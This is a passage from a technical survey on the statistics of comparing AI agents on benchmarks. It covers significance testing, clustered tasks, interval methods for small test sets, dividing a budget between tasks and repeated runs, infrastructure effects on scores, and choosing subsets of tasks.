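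Srinivasan and Menzies extracted 58,197 task results from 379 of the project's 380 public archives. They dropped four benchmarks with incomplete records. On the other seven, they kept the tasks that the full runs shared. This left 262 full runs and 5,371 possible pairs. They applied the exact McNemar test to each pair.

When many pairs of agents are compared, some differences will look significant by chance. SWE-bench Verified Mini alone has 561 pairs, so a 5% error rate could produce up to 28 false positives if all the agents were equally good. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the differences declared significant should be false.

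| Benchmark | Tasks | Full runs | Pairs not distinguished | Floor | Minimum detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 15 | 21.9% | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 35 | 32.4% | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 34 | 40.1% | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 45 | 61 | 67.5% | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 47 | 79.8% | 12.0 | 30.2 |
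| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 38 | 100% | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 32 | 100% | 18.2 | 22.8 |

The minimum detectable differences come from simulations that used the disagreement observed between agents and the uncorrected 5% threshold. The correction would make them larger. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, one agent has to be about 21 points better than another before the test will usually detect the difference, and most buyers would care about smaller differences than that.

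The percentages also depend on how far apart the agents' scores are. Mini distinguishes 60% of its pairs because its 34 full runs include some very weak ones. On AssistantBench, the best and worst scores are 15.2 points apart, less than the floor of 18.2 points, so the benchmark could not have distinguished any pair. On SciCode, the range of scores is about as wide as the floor. Removing the correction would change little, leaving 36.9% of pairs on Mini and 97.7% on SciCode undistinguished.

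These limits affect purchases. The most accurate agent on Mini cost $170.78 for the 48 tasks. Another agent cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points (seven tasks) less, but the test could not distinguish the two. A lead of seven is significant at the uncorrected 5% level only if the cheaper agent passed at most one task that the other failed. If each agent's count includes only tasks the other failed, 8 against 1 gives p = 0.04 and 9 against 2 gives p = 0.07.

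Srinivasan and Menzies also ranked the agents whose accuracy no cheaper agent matched. Moving from one of these agents to the next more expensive one brought a significant gain in accuracy in only 8 of 35 cases, 4 of them on USACO.

The leaderboard's charts do not show this uncertainty. According to the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page, the error bars run from the lowest to the highest score across an agent's full runs. They measure variation between runs and do not indicate how the scores would change with other tasks. An agent with a single full run has no spread.

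### Why "not distinguished" does not mean "equal"

A non-significant result may mean that two agents are about equally good, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. The confidence interval for the gap helps distinguish these cases. In the example of 28 passes against 25, the gap is 6 points with a standard error of 6.6, so the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +19 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest advantage for B to a large advantage for A.

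Supporting a claim that two agents are equal requires choosing a margin, the largest score gap that would not matter in practice. The usual test is whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. Srinivasan and Menzies applied this test with a margin of 10 points. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only 4.8% of agent pairs passed, although 40.1% were not significantly different. On SciCode, 75.7% passed. Both benchmarks leave many pairs undistinguished, but only SciCode provides much evidence that the agents' scores are close.

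Demonstrating equality takes about as many tasks as demonstrating a difference. If two agents are truly equal, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of meeting the requirement is about

n = 8.6d / margin²

If two agents get different results on 20% of tasks, a comparison needs about 170 tasks for a margin of 10 points and about 690 for a margin of 5.

Agent A may also be statistically indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C. Liu and colleagues found no significant gap between neighbours in their top thirty, but 194 of the 435 possible pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple tests, and 41 still did after a strict correction. A developer who repeatedly switches to a slightly cheaper agent because each is "not significantly worse" than the last can therefore lose a lot of accuracy overall.

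### Tasks from the same repository

The calculations so far treat tasks as independent. Tasks from one repository share code, conventions and often a level of difficulty, so their results tend to move together, and statisticians call such a group a cluster. If each repository supplies t tasks and the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same repository is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

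design effect = 1 + (t − 1)ρ

With 25 tasks per repository and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 50 tasks carry as much information as about 15 independent ones (50/3.4). Ren and colleagues used a set with this structure, made up of 25 Django and 25 Sphinx tasks. Verified Mini has the same structure.

A correlation of 0.1 is high for SWE-bench. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated the correlation from the public results of 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. It was typically about 0.035, and 90% of submissions were between 0.007 and 0.073. At 0.035, the 50 tasks give about as much information as 27 independent ones. Much of the correlation arises because some repositories have harder tasks than others, and it fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for difficulty.

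The reliability of a comparison between two agents depends on how the differences between their scores correlate across tasks. If Django tasks are easier for both agents, that effect largely cancels, but it does not if one agent is relatively better at Django. Qiu's estimates are for single scores, so they are only a rough guide to comparisons.

Adding tasks from the same few repositories soon adds little information. If results on tasks from the same repository have correlation ρ, R repositories can never provide more information than R/ρ independent tasks. For two repositories, that limit is 20 tasks at a correlation of 0.1 and 57 at 0.035. Planning should therefore include the design effect, the factor by which this correlation increases the number of tasks needed. If detecting a 10-point gap takes 150 independent tasks, then at a correlation of 0.1 it takes 510 tasks with 25 per repository,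 but only 210 with five per repository.

This penalty applies when the conclusion is about repositories in general. It does not apply for someone who maintains only Django and Sphinx, because they can treat those two repositories as the whole target.

### Why clustered standard errors fail with two repositories

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of clustering from the results themselves. With s for the result on each task and s̄ for the overall average, the formula is

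clustered SE = (1/n) √( Σ over clusters of [ Σ within the cluster of (s − s̄) ]² )

If tasks in the same cluster tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations from the average add up and the standard error grows. When comparing two agents, the difference between their scores on each task takes the place of s.

The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. He also uses an invented comparison to show how the adjustment can change a conclusion. One model leads another by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Despite the 2,500 items, the clustered 95% interval runs from −0.7 to +6.1 points, so the lead is not significant.

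The method needs many clusters, because two repositories are too few to estimate how much pass rates vary across repositories. With two repositories that have the same number of tasks, the standard error is about 0.35 times the difference between their pass rates. If an agent passes 18 of 25 Django tasks and 12 of 25 Sphinx tasks, the standard error is 8.5 points. If it passes 15 of each, the standard error is zero, although the ordinary formula, which ignores clustering, gives about 7 points.

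Qiu tested a closely related method, the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole repositories and calculates a confidence interval from the spread of the results. Each test set had 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A good 95% interval would contain the agent's score on all 500 tasks about 95% of the time.

| Source of the 40 tasks | Spread of scores, relative to 40 random tasks | Intervals that contain the 500-task score |
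| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 0.96 | 91% |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 1.10 | 82% |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 1.25 | 53% |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 1.16 | 0% |

With two repositories, a resample contains either one of them twice or both once, so the interval runs from one repository's pass rate to the other's. The pass rates of two randomly chosen repositories fall on opposite sides of the middle about half the time, which explains the 53%. With one repository, every resample is the same and the interval has no width.

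Estimating the correlation from other data works better. Qiu estimated it from earlier submissions to the same benchmark and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The intervals from concentrated test sets then contained the 500-task score 94% to 95% of the time. Even three earlier submissions gave a usable estimate for a typical agent, but the correlation varies enough between agents that the estimate could be wrong for any particular one.

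In the table, five tasks from each of eight repositories also gave slightly steadier scores than 40 random tasks, which supports spreading tasks across repositories. But taking equal numbers from each repository changes the mix of tasks, and Qiu found that this lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. The scores therefore need reweighting, as they would with any other unrepresentative mix.

### Intervals for small test sets

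Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases and bases his standard errors on the central limit theorem. Under the theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue that it fails below a few hundred.

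A simulation used test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true pass rates to measure how often each type of confidence interval contained the true rate. The normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller sets. The ordinary bootstrap also performed poorly, because resampling a small set cannot produce outcomes that the set lacks.

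For a single pass rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. If an agent passes k of n tasks, the 95% Wilson interval is

( k + 1.92 ± 1.96 √( k(n − k)/n + 0.96 ) ) / ( n + 3.84 )

The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every pass rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely and updates it with the results. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, whose middle 95% is the interval. For 50 tasks the methods give:

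| Tasks passed | Normal interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 of 50 | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% | 36.6% to 63.4% |
| 48 of 50 | 90.6% to 101.4% | 86.5% to 98.9% | 86.5% to 98.8% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 93.0% to 99.9% |

The choice between the normal and Wilson intervals makes almost no difference for an agent that passes half the tasks, but it matters a great deal when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The Python library SciPy includes both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson, so there is little reason to use the normal interval on a small benchmark.

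Bowyer and colleagues recommend comparing two agents on the same tasks with a Bayesian model of the paired results, and they provide code for it. The model gives an interval for the gap between the agents and a probability that one is better than the other, which is closer to what most readers want than a p-value. Like this model, the exact McNemar test does not use the normal approximation, so its false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% on small sets as long as the tasks are independent.

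Their Bayesian model for clustered questions was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size. But when the clusters are repositories, a user would have to replace the model's default assumption about clusters with a value from earlier results. The default implies a typical correlation of about 0.6, which may suit several questions on one reading passage but is far above the 0.035 that Qiu measured on SWE-bench Verified. With only two repositories, there would be too little data to correct the default, and the interval would be much too wide.

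## How many runs each task needs

The calculations so far have mostly assumed one run per task. Running each task several times reduces only part of the error. How much it helps depends on how consistent the agent is and on whether the conclusion is about the tasks in the test set or about similar tasks in general.

### Why identical runs end differently

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one, so two runs from the same starting point should in theory be identical.

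In practice, repeated runs of the same task differ. Computers round numbers, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. An agent also acts on what the model writes, so a different word can lead to a different command, result and plan.

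*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task, which was to add a method to Paginator, a part of Django that splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. In one run, the model then planned to search for the Paginator class, searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the other, it planned to check the Django source code, searched a whole directory and solved the task.

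Setting the temperature to 0 delays the point at which runs of the same task diverge, but does not prevent it. With DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Scores varied as much from run to run at temperature 0 as at 1.0, and the pass rate in one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore measure a worse agent and still not get repeatable results.

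Repeated runs of a task often reach the same verdict by different paths, but how often the verdict changes varies a lot between agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, ran the model Astra five times on 50 tasks. Astra passed 42 tasks every time, failed six every time, and had mixed results on two. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a less steady model, GLM-5.1, and got mixed results on 16 of 32 test points in five runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It solved 10 tasks in every run, 35 in only some runs, and 83 in none.

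### Splitting the variance

To put Miller's split of the variance into a formula, let p_i be the agent's chance of passing task i. The between-task variance B is the variance of these chances across tasks. The within-task variance W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). A task that the agent always passes or always fails adds nothing to W, and a task on which its chance is 50% adds the most. For pass-or-fail results, B and W add up to p(1 − p), the variance in the ordinary standard-error formula. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the pass rate is

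Var = B/n + W/(nK)

More tasks reduce both terms, while more runs reduce only the second. Suppose B is 0.15 and W is 0.10, which fits an agent with a pass rate of 50%. The standard errors are then:

| Design | Total runs | Error for similar tasks in general | Error for the listed tasks only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 50 tasks, five runs each | 250 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
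| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 5.5 | 0 |
| 250 tasks, one run each | 250 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

For a conclusion about similar tasks in general, running 50 tasks five times each costs as much as running 250 tasks once, but leaves an error almost twice as large. Even unlimited repeats of the 50 tasks would only reduce the error to 5.5 points. Runs of the same task form a cluster, as tasks from the same repository do. Their correlation is B/(B + W), here 0.6, which gives a design effect of 3.4. The 250 runs on 50 tasks therefore carry about as much information as 74 tasks run once.

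If the tester cares only about those 50 tasks, B drops out of the formula. Five runs per task then cut the error from 4.5 points to 2.0, and more runs can make it as small as the tester likes.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, conclude that a tester with a fixed number of runs should run every available task once before running any task twice. The variance of the mean score is B/n + W/(nK), where n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. If the total number of runs nK is fixed, the second term is constant, so the variance is smallest when n is as large as possible. In their example, B is five times W and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than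 running 10 tasks 40 times each.

The paper also gives a formula that divides p(1 − p) by the total number of runs, nK, as if the runs were independent. For 50 tasks with five runs each, this would give a standard error of 3.2 points instead of 5.8. The confidence intervals in its results tables don't treat the runs as independent, but anyone who copies the formula will understate the standard error.

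The rule assumes that a new task costs no more than another run of an old one. This is true for a public benchmark with unused tasks, but not for a team that has to write its own. If a task costs c_task to write and check, and a run costs c_run, the best number of runs per task is

K = √( (W/B) × (c_task / c_run) )

With the values above, if a task costs $200 to write and $2 per run, K is about 8. When tasks are expensive to write, there is good reason to repeat runs even if the conclusion is about tasks in general.

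### Estimating run-to-run variation

Papers often run a whole benchmark three times and report the standard deviation of the three scores, but three runs give a poor estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the reported one. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web development benchmark with 32 applications, used this method for its closed-source models. It warns that the resulting standard deviations are coarse and leave out variation from the choice of applications, so score gaps of about 0.01 do not establish a ranking. It reports population standard deviations, which for three runs are 18% lower than the usual sample standard deviations.

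Per-task results give a much better estimate from the same runs, and Wang (2025) also recommends using them in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. A task with c passes in K runs contributes c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)), and the average over all tasks estimates W. With two runs per task, the estimate is half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. If two runs of a 500-task benchmark disagree on 100 tasks, the estimate of W is 0.10, and the standard deviation of a single run's score on those 500 tasks is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points.

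For Astra's 50 tasks, W is only 0.008. When a single full run is used to estimate performance on similar tasks, the standard error is 4.7 points, and unlimited repeats would lower it to about 4.6. The small coding agent is a less extreme case, because inconsistency makes up 34% of the variance in its results. A benchmark with one run per task gives no estimate of W. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which ran each of its 24 tasks once per condition, acknowledges this limitation.

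### Repeats in a comparison of two agents

Repeats usually help more in a comparison than the figures for a single score suggest. For the gap between two agents on the same tasks,

Var(gap) = B_d/n + W_d/(nK)

Here B_d is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' chances of success, and W_d is the sum of their within-task variances. Pairing cancels most of the shared difficulty, so B_d is usually much smaller than B. The agents' random failures do not cancel, so W_d is larger than either agent's W.

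Suppose W is 0.10 for each agent, so that W_d is 0.20, and B_d is 0.03. With 50 tasks run once, the standard error of the gap is 6.8 points. Running each task five times reduces it to 3.7, while running 250 tasks once reduces it to 3.0. Adding tasks is still better than repeating them, but only slightly, so repeats are well worth running when a benchmark has no more tasks to add.

Wang measured task noise (the standard error from the choice of problems) and run noise (the standard error from inconsistent answers) on many benchmarks, mostly with language models answering questions. Run noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, task noise was typically less than half of run noise. When two training variants of one model were compared on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. Averaging 36 predictions per task in that comparison would cut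 the total error to roughly a quarter.

A comparison can sometimes avoid run noise altogether. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tested rules for stopping a coding agent early, for example once its own tests have passed twice on the same patch. Such a rule does not affect anything the agent does before it stops, so the researchers could grade the patch at the stopping point of a recorded run and compare it with the final patch from the same run.

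By their calculation, detecting a 2-point change this way takes 56 tasks. With separate runs for the two versions, it takes 1,184 tasks at two runs each or 296 at eight. Quadrupling the runs per task cuts the number of tasks to a quarter, as the formula predicts when almost all the noise comes from the runs. The shortcut depends on faithful recordings and works only for changes that don't affect the earlier steps, so a new prompt or model needs new runs.

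### Nine runs or 120 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues provide the largest direct measurement of run-to-run variation in agents. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This produced 60,000 trajectories, each a full record of the text, commands and results from one attempt at a task. Each configuration's highest and lowest scores across its ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

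The range of ten scores overstates how far two single runs typically differ, so the standard deviation is more useful. It ran from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On 500 tasks the median corresponds to a W of about 0.11, close to the value in the examples above. To detect a true gap Δ with 80% power when the standard deviation is σ, each agent needs about

runs = 15.7 (σ/Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gap of 2 points takes nine full runs per agent, and detecting a gap of 1 point takes 36. Comparing two agents at the 1-point level would take 36,000 attempts. At $2 each, about the average cost on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they would cost $72,000.

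Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gives nearly the opposite advice. The study concerns files such as AGENTS.md, in which developers describe a project's conventions for coding agents. Khatri ran 17 tasks from three repositories, each three times under each of three conditions: no context file, the whole file in the prompt, and a set of pages the agent could consult. Claude Code attempted 15 of the tasks and Codex all 17.

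Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without the file and 55.6% under each of the other two conditions. Codex passed 58.8% without the file, and 56.9% and 52.9% under the other two. None of these differences was significant, but in Khatri's simulations the test detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take about 120 to 200 tasks, and Khatri concludes that a study needs more tasks, not more repeats.

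The advice is sound, but Khatri's simulation is poor evidence against repeats. Raising the number of runs per task from three to ten increased the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which Khatri describes as barely helping. A power of 58% is still too low for a reliable test, but by the normal approximation, increasing the number of tasks by the same factor would raise power from 13% to only about 33%.

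The better argument for more tasks is that Khatri's question is about context files in general. The agents always passed or always failed most of the 17 tasks, and more runs of those tasks would reveal little. The tasks with mixed results also mostly differed between the two agents. Of the 15 tasks that both attempted, six had mixed results for only one agent. A set of 17 tasks may contain only a handful on which a context file could make a visible difference to a given agent.

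The nine runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend are enough to show a 2-point difference on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. But their formula leaves out B_d, the variance across tasks in the true difference between two agents, so nine runs may not be enough to show the same difference on similar tasks in general. If B_d is 0.03, the standard error on 500 tasks is still 0.8 points with unlimited runs, and the smallest gap detectable 80% of the time is 2.2 points. No number of runs would reliably detect a 1-point gap between two such agents. For two versions of the same agent, B_d may be much smaller, in which case more runs can make a gap that small detectable.

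### Fifty-two runs of one task

A team that wants an agent for only one job can treat that job as its whole population of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this case with a single machine-learning task. The agent had to improve a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the program's AUC on a million flights that the agent never saw. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They paired three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times.

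The pairings' average scores were within 0.0095 of each other, while the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107. These figures leave out ten runs that broke the task's data rules. For scaffolds that used the same model, the researchers compared every possible set of three runs from one pairing with every possible set of three from another. The weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of these comparisons. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting the differences between scaffolds would take about 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

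Few teams will pay for 113 runs, and few need to. A difference that takes that many runs to detect is small compared with the random variation between runs, so a team that uses the agent once would hardly notice it. A larger model from the same family raised the average by 0.0091, a difference that about 21 runs of each version would be enough to detect.

Even 52 runs measured performance on only one task with one year's flights. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the gain over the original program shrank to about a third of its size, and the spread between the pairings' averages fell from 0.0095 to 0.0021. Much of what the repeated runs had measured so precisely was specific to the first year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka say that benchmarks with many tasks and few runs instead measure how an agent does across a range of tasks.

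### Reporting consistency

Users also care about how much an agent varies from run to run. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest has the same 50% pass rate as one with an even chance on every task. A user can learn which jobs to give the first agent. The second is unpredictable, but it will probably succeed if someone can check its work and rerun it when it fails.

Two measures separate these cases. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent passed a task in c of m runs, then for that task

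pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. With six passes in ten runs, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 17%. For the two agents with a pass rate of 50%, the consistent one scores 50% on both measures at any k. The other has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold. For Devstral-2 in a simpler scaffold, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Astra's pass@5 on the computer-use tasks was only 0.8 points above its pass rate of 87.2%. A high pass@k is useful only if a test or a person can pick out the successful attempt.

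*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency as the average of (2p_i − 1)² over tasks. This equals 1 − 4W, so it runs from 0 for an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task to 1 for an agent whose result on each task never varies. With few runs per task, the estimate is too high on average. If the true value is 0.60, five runs per task give an average estimate of 0.68.

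Researchers ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on 26 tau-bench Airline tasks, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. All the models were only modestly consistent, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more. But an agent that always fails also counts as perfectly consistent, which may explain part of this result.

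Mustahsan and colleagues propose the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = B / (B + W)

Two search-equipped models each made 64 attempts at every one of GAIA's 165 public questions, which come in three levels of difficulty. Another model graded the answers, so any inconsistency in its grading also counts towards W. The last two columns below follow from the reported variances and coefficients.

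| GAIA level | Model | Pass rate | ICC | W | Standard deviation of one run's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 3.8 points |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 3.2 |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 2.7 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 2.7 |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 4.1 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 6.0 |

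GPT-4o's ICC on level 3 is low mainly because it failed nearly every question, which left little difference between questions to measure. Mustahsan and colleagues call its single-run results essentially unreliable because of this low ICC, but its score varied less from run to run than GPT-5's. The ICC depends on how varied the tasks are as well as on how consistent the agent is, so two agents' ICCs are hard to compare when their pass rates are far apart.

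For the same reason, their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises is too strict. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents, GPT-5 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o 63.5%, both with web search. GPT-5 had the lower ICC, 0.496 against 0.735. With 64 runs per question, the gap in accuracy is about 20 standard errors, counting run noise alone, so GPT-5 clearly did better on these 50 questions.

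The paper also reports that the ICC takes 8 to 16 runs to settle on the easier GAIA levels and about 32 on level 3. Much of this delay occurs because the paper estimates B from the variance of the observed task averages, which includes run noise of W/K. Subtracting W/K removes most of the drift, so a tester can get a usable estimate from far fewer runs. For planning, B and W are more useful separately than as a ratio.

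### Infrastructure effects that repeats cannot reveal

Repeating a task averages out only what changes from one run to the next. If an agent runs out of memory on the same three tasks every time, its score will be stable but too low. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* notes that this kind of analysis does not detect systematic bias.

Anthropic investigated such an effect after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but shut it down if it used more, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system was more lenient. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on the same tasks under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit.

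Raising the strict limit to three times the recommended resources cut the share of runs that failed because of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the pass rate did not change significantly, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut infrastructure errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the pass rate by almost 4 points, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that the limits had ruled out. The total gain in pass rate from the strict limit to no limit was the 6 points mentioned earlier (p < 0.01).

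A container's memory limit can favour one agent over another. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical network, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes little memory. Running both kinds of model on the same machine removes any effect they share, but the choice of memory limit still favours one kind.

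Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs each, varying only the memory. The pass rate rose with each increase in memory, but was only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic reports no p-value for this difference. If W was about 0.10 and each setting had ten runs per problem, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. A smaller effect is plausible because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

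More repeats can even make a false conclusion look stronger. Suppose two agents are equally good, but one tester runs agent A on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without limits and another runs agent B under strict limits, which gives A a 6-point advantage. If W is 0.10 for each agent, run noise gives the gap a standard error of 4.7 points after one full run each, and nobody would conclude much from it. After nine full runs each, the standard error is 1.6 points and the gap is 3.8 standard errors. The testers will then mistake an accurately measured difference between the two setups for a difference between the agents.

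Detecting such an effect requires changing the setup on purpose. If S is the variance of the score across reasonable setups and the tester uses L of them, the variance of the average score includes a term S/L, which neither more tasks nor more runs can reduce. A tester who uses only one setup cannot estimate S. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its models responded more slowly at busy times, though it did not measure this. It suggests spreading runs over several times and days. Alternating between the agents within each session would also keep a slow period from lowering only one agent's score.

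Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, even with matched setups, if each agent runs each task only once. The advice matters more for large benchmarks and for scores averaged over many runs, where the published error bars may be smaller than the change in score caused by a memory limit.

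## When a subset can stand in for the full benchmark

More tasks and runs make a comparison more reliable but also more expensive. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected the costs of full runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The median agent cost $163 on the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, $140 on GAIA and $22 on tau-bench Airline. One full run on each of seven benchmarks cost about $800. On SWE-bench Verified Mini alone, costs ranged from $0.08 to $32 per task, partly because models' prices differ. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

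Some published costs of benchmark runs are wrong. When Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated them from the token logs, the cost of one run fell from $1,789.67 to $180.13, probably because the original figure counted cached tokens twice. But full runs are expensive even with correct accounting. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one pass over all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with three frontier models at $715 to $935. A team that tested 30 changes to its agent this way would spend more than $21,000.

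Running fewer tasks is the obvious way to save on evaluation. Research on subsets usually measures error by how far a subset's score is from the full benchmark's, so even a subset with no error still has the full benchmark's weaknesses, such as Verified Mini's restriction to two repositories.

### Ways to choose the tasks

The simplest method is to draw k of the n tasks at random and report the pass rate. Its standard error, relative to the full score, is about

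SE = √( p(1−p)/k × (1 − k/n) )

The standard error of a subset's score shrinks as the subset covers more of the benchmark. For an agent that passes half the tasks, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points with 100 of 500 tasks and 2.2 with 250. The error stays large on a short benchmark, where 20 of 50 tasks give 8.7 points.

A random draw needs no earlier results. Most other methods start from a table of which earlier agents passed which tasks:

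- Stratified selection works as before, for example with bands of difficulty as the strata.
- The method of *Anchor Points* (2023) groups tasks that the same models tend to get right. It runs one task per group and weights the result by the group's size, so a task that represents 12 of 50 counts for 24% of the score.
- Greedy selection adds one task at a time, always the one that most improves a prediction of the full score.
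- Difficulty filtering keeps the tasks that a middling share of earlier agents passed.

Many methods then use a regression to predict the full score from results on the chosen tasks. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions whose results track the full score without duplicating one another. With complete results from 30 earlier language models and 5% of the questions, their method predicted scores better than older methods. The advantage disappeared when very few earlier models were available.

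### Why tasks near a 50% pass rate tell most

Difficulty filtering rests on item response theory, a family of models that estimate the difficulty of tasks and the ability of agents together from passes and fails. A common version gives an agent of ability θ this chance of passing a task of difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An agent's chance of solving a task follows an S-shaped logistic curve that depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The parameter a, called discrimination, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a is 1 for every task, so an agent one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and an agent three units above has a 95% chance.

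A result tells most about ability where a small change in ability makes a large change in the chance of passing. The slope of the curve is a·p(1−p), and the variance of a single result is p(1−p). Fisher information, the standard measure of how much a result narrows down θ, is the squared slope divided by the variance:

information = a² p(1−p)

A task gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent has a 50% chance of solving it. At 30% or 70%, the task gives 84% of that maximum, and at 10% or 90% it gives 36%. Twenty tasks at 50% therefore give about as much information as 56 tasks at 10%.

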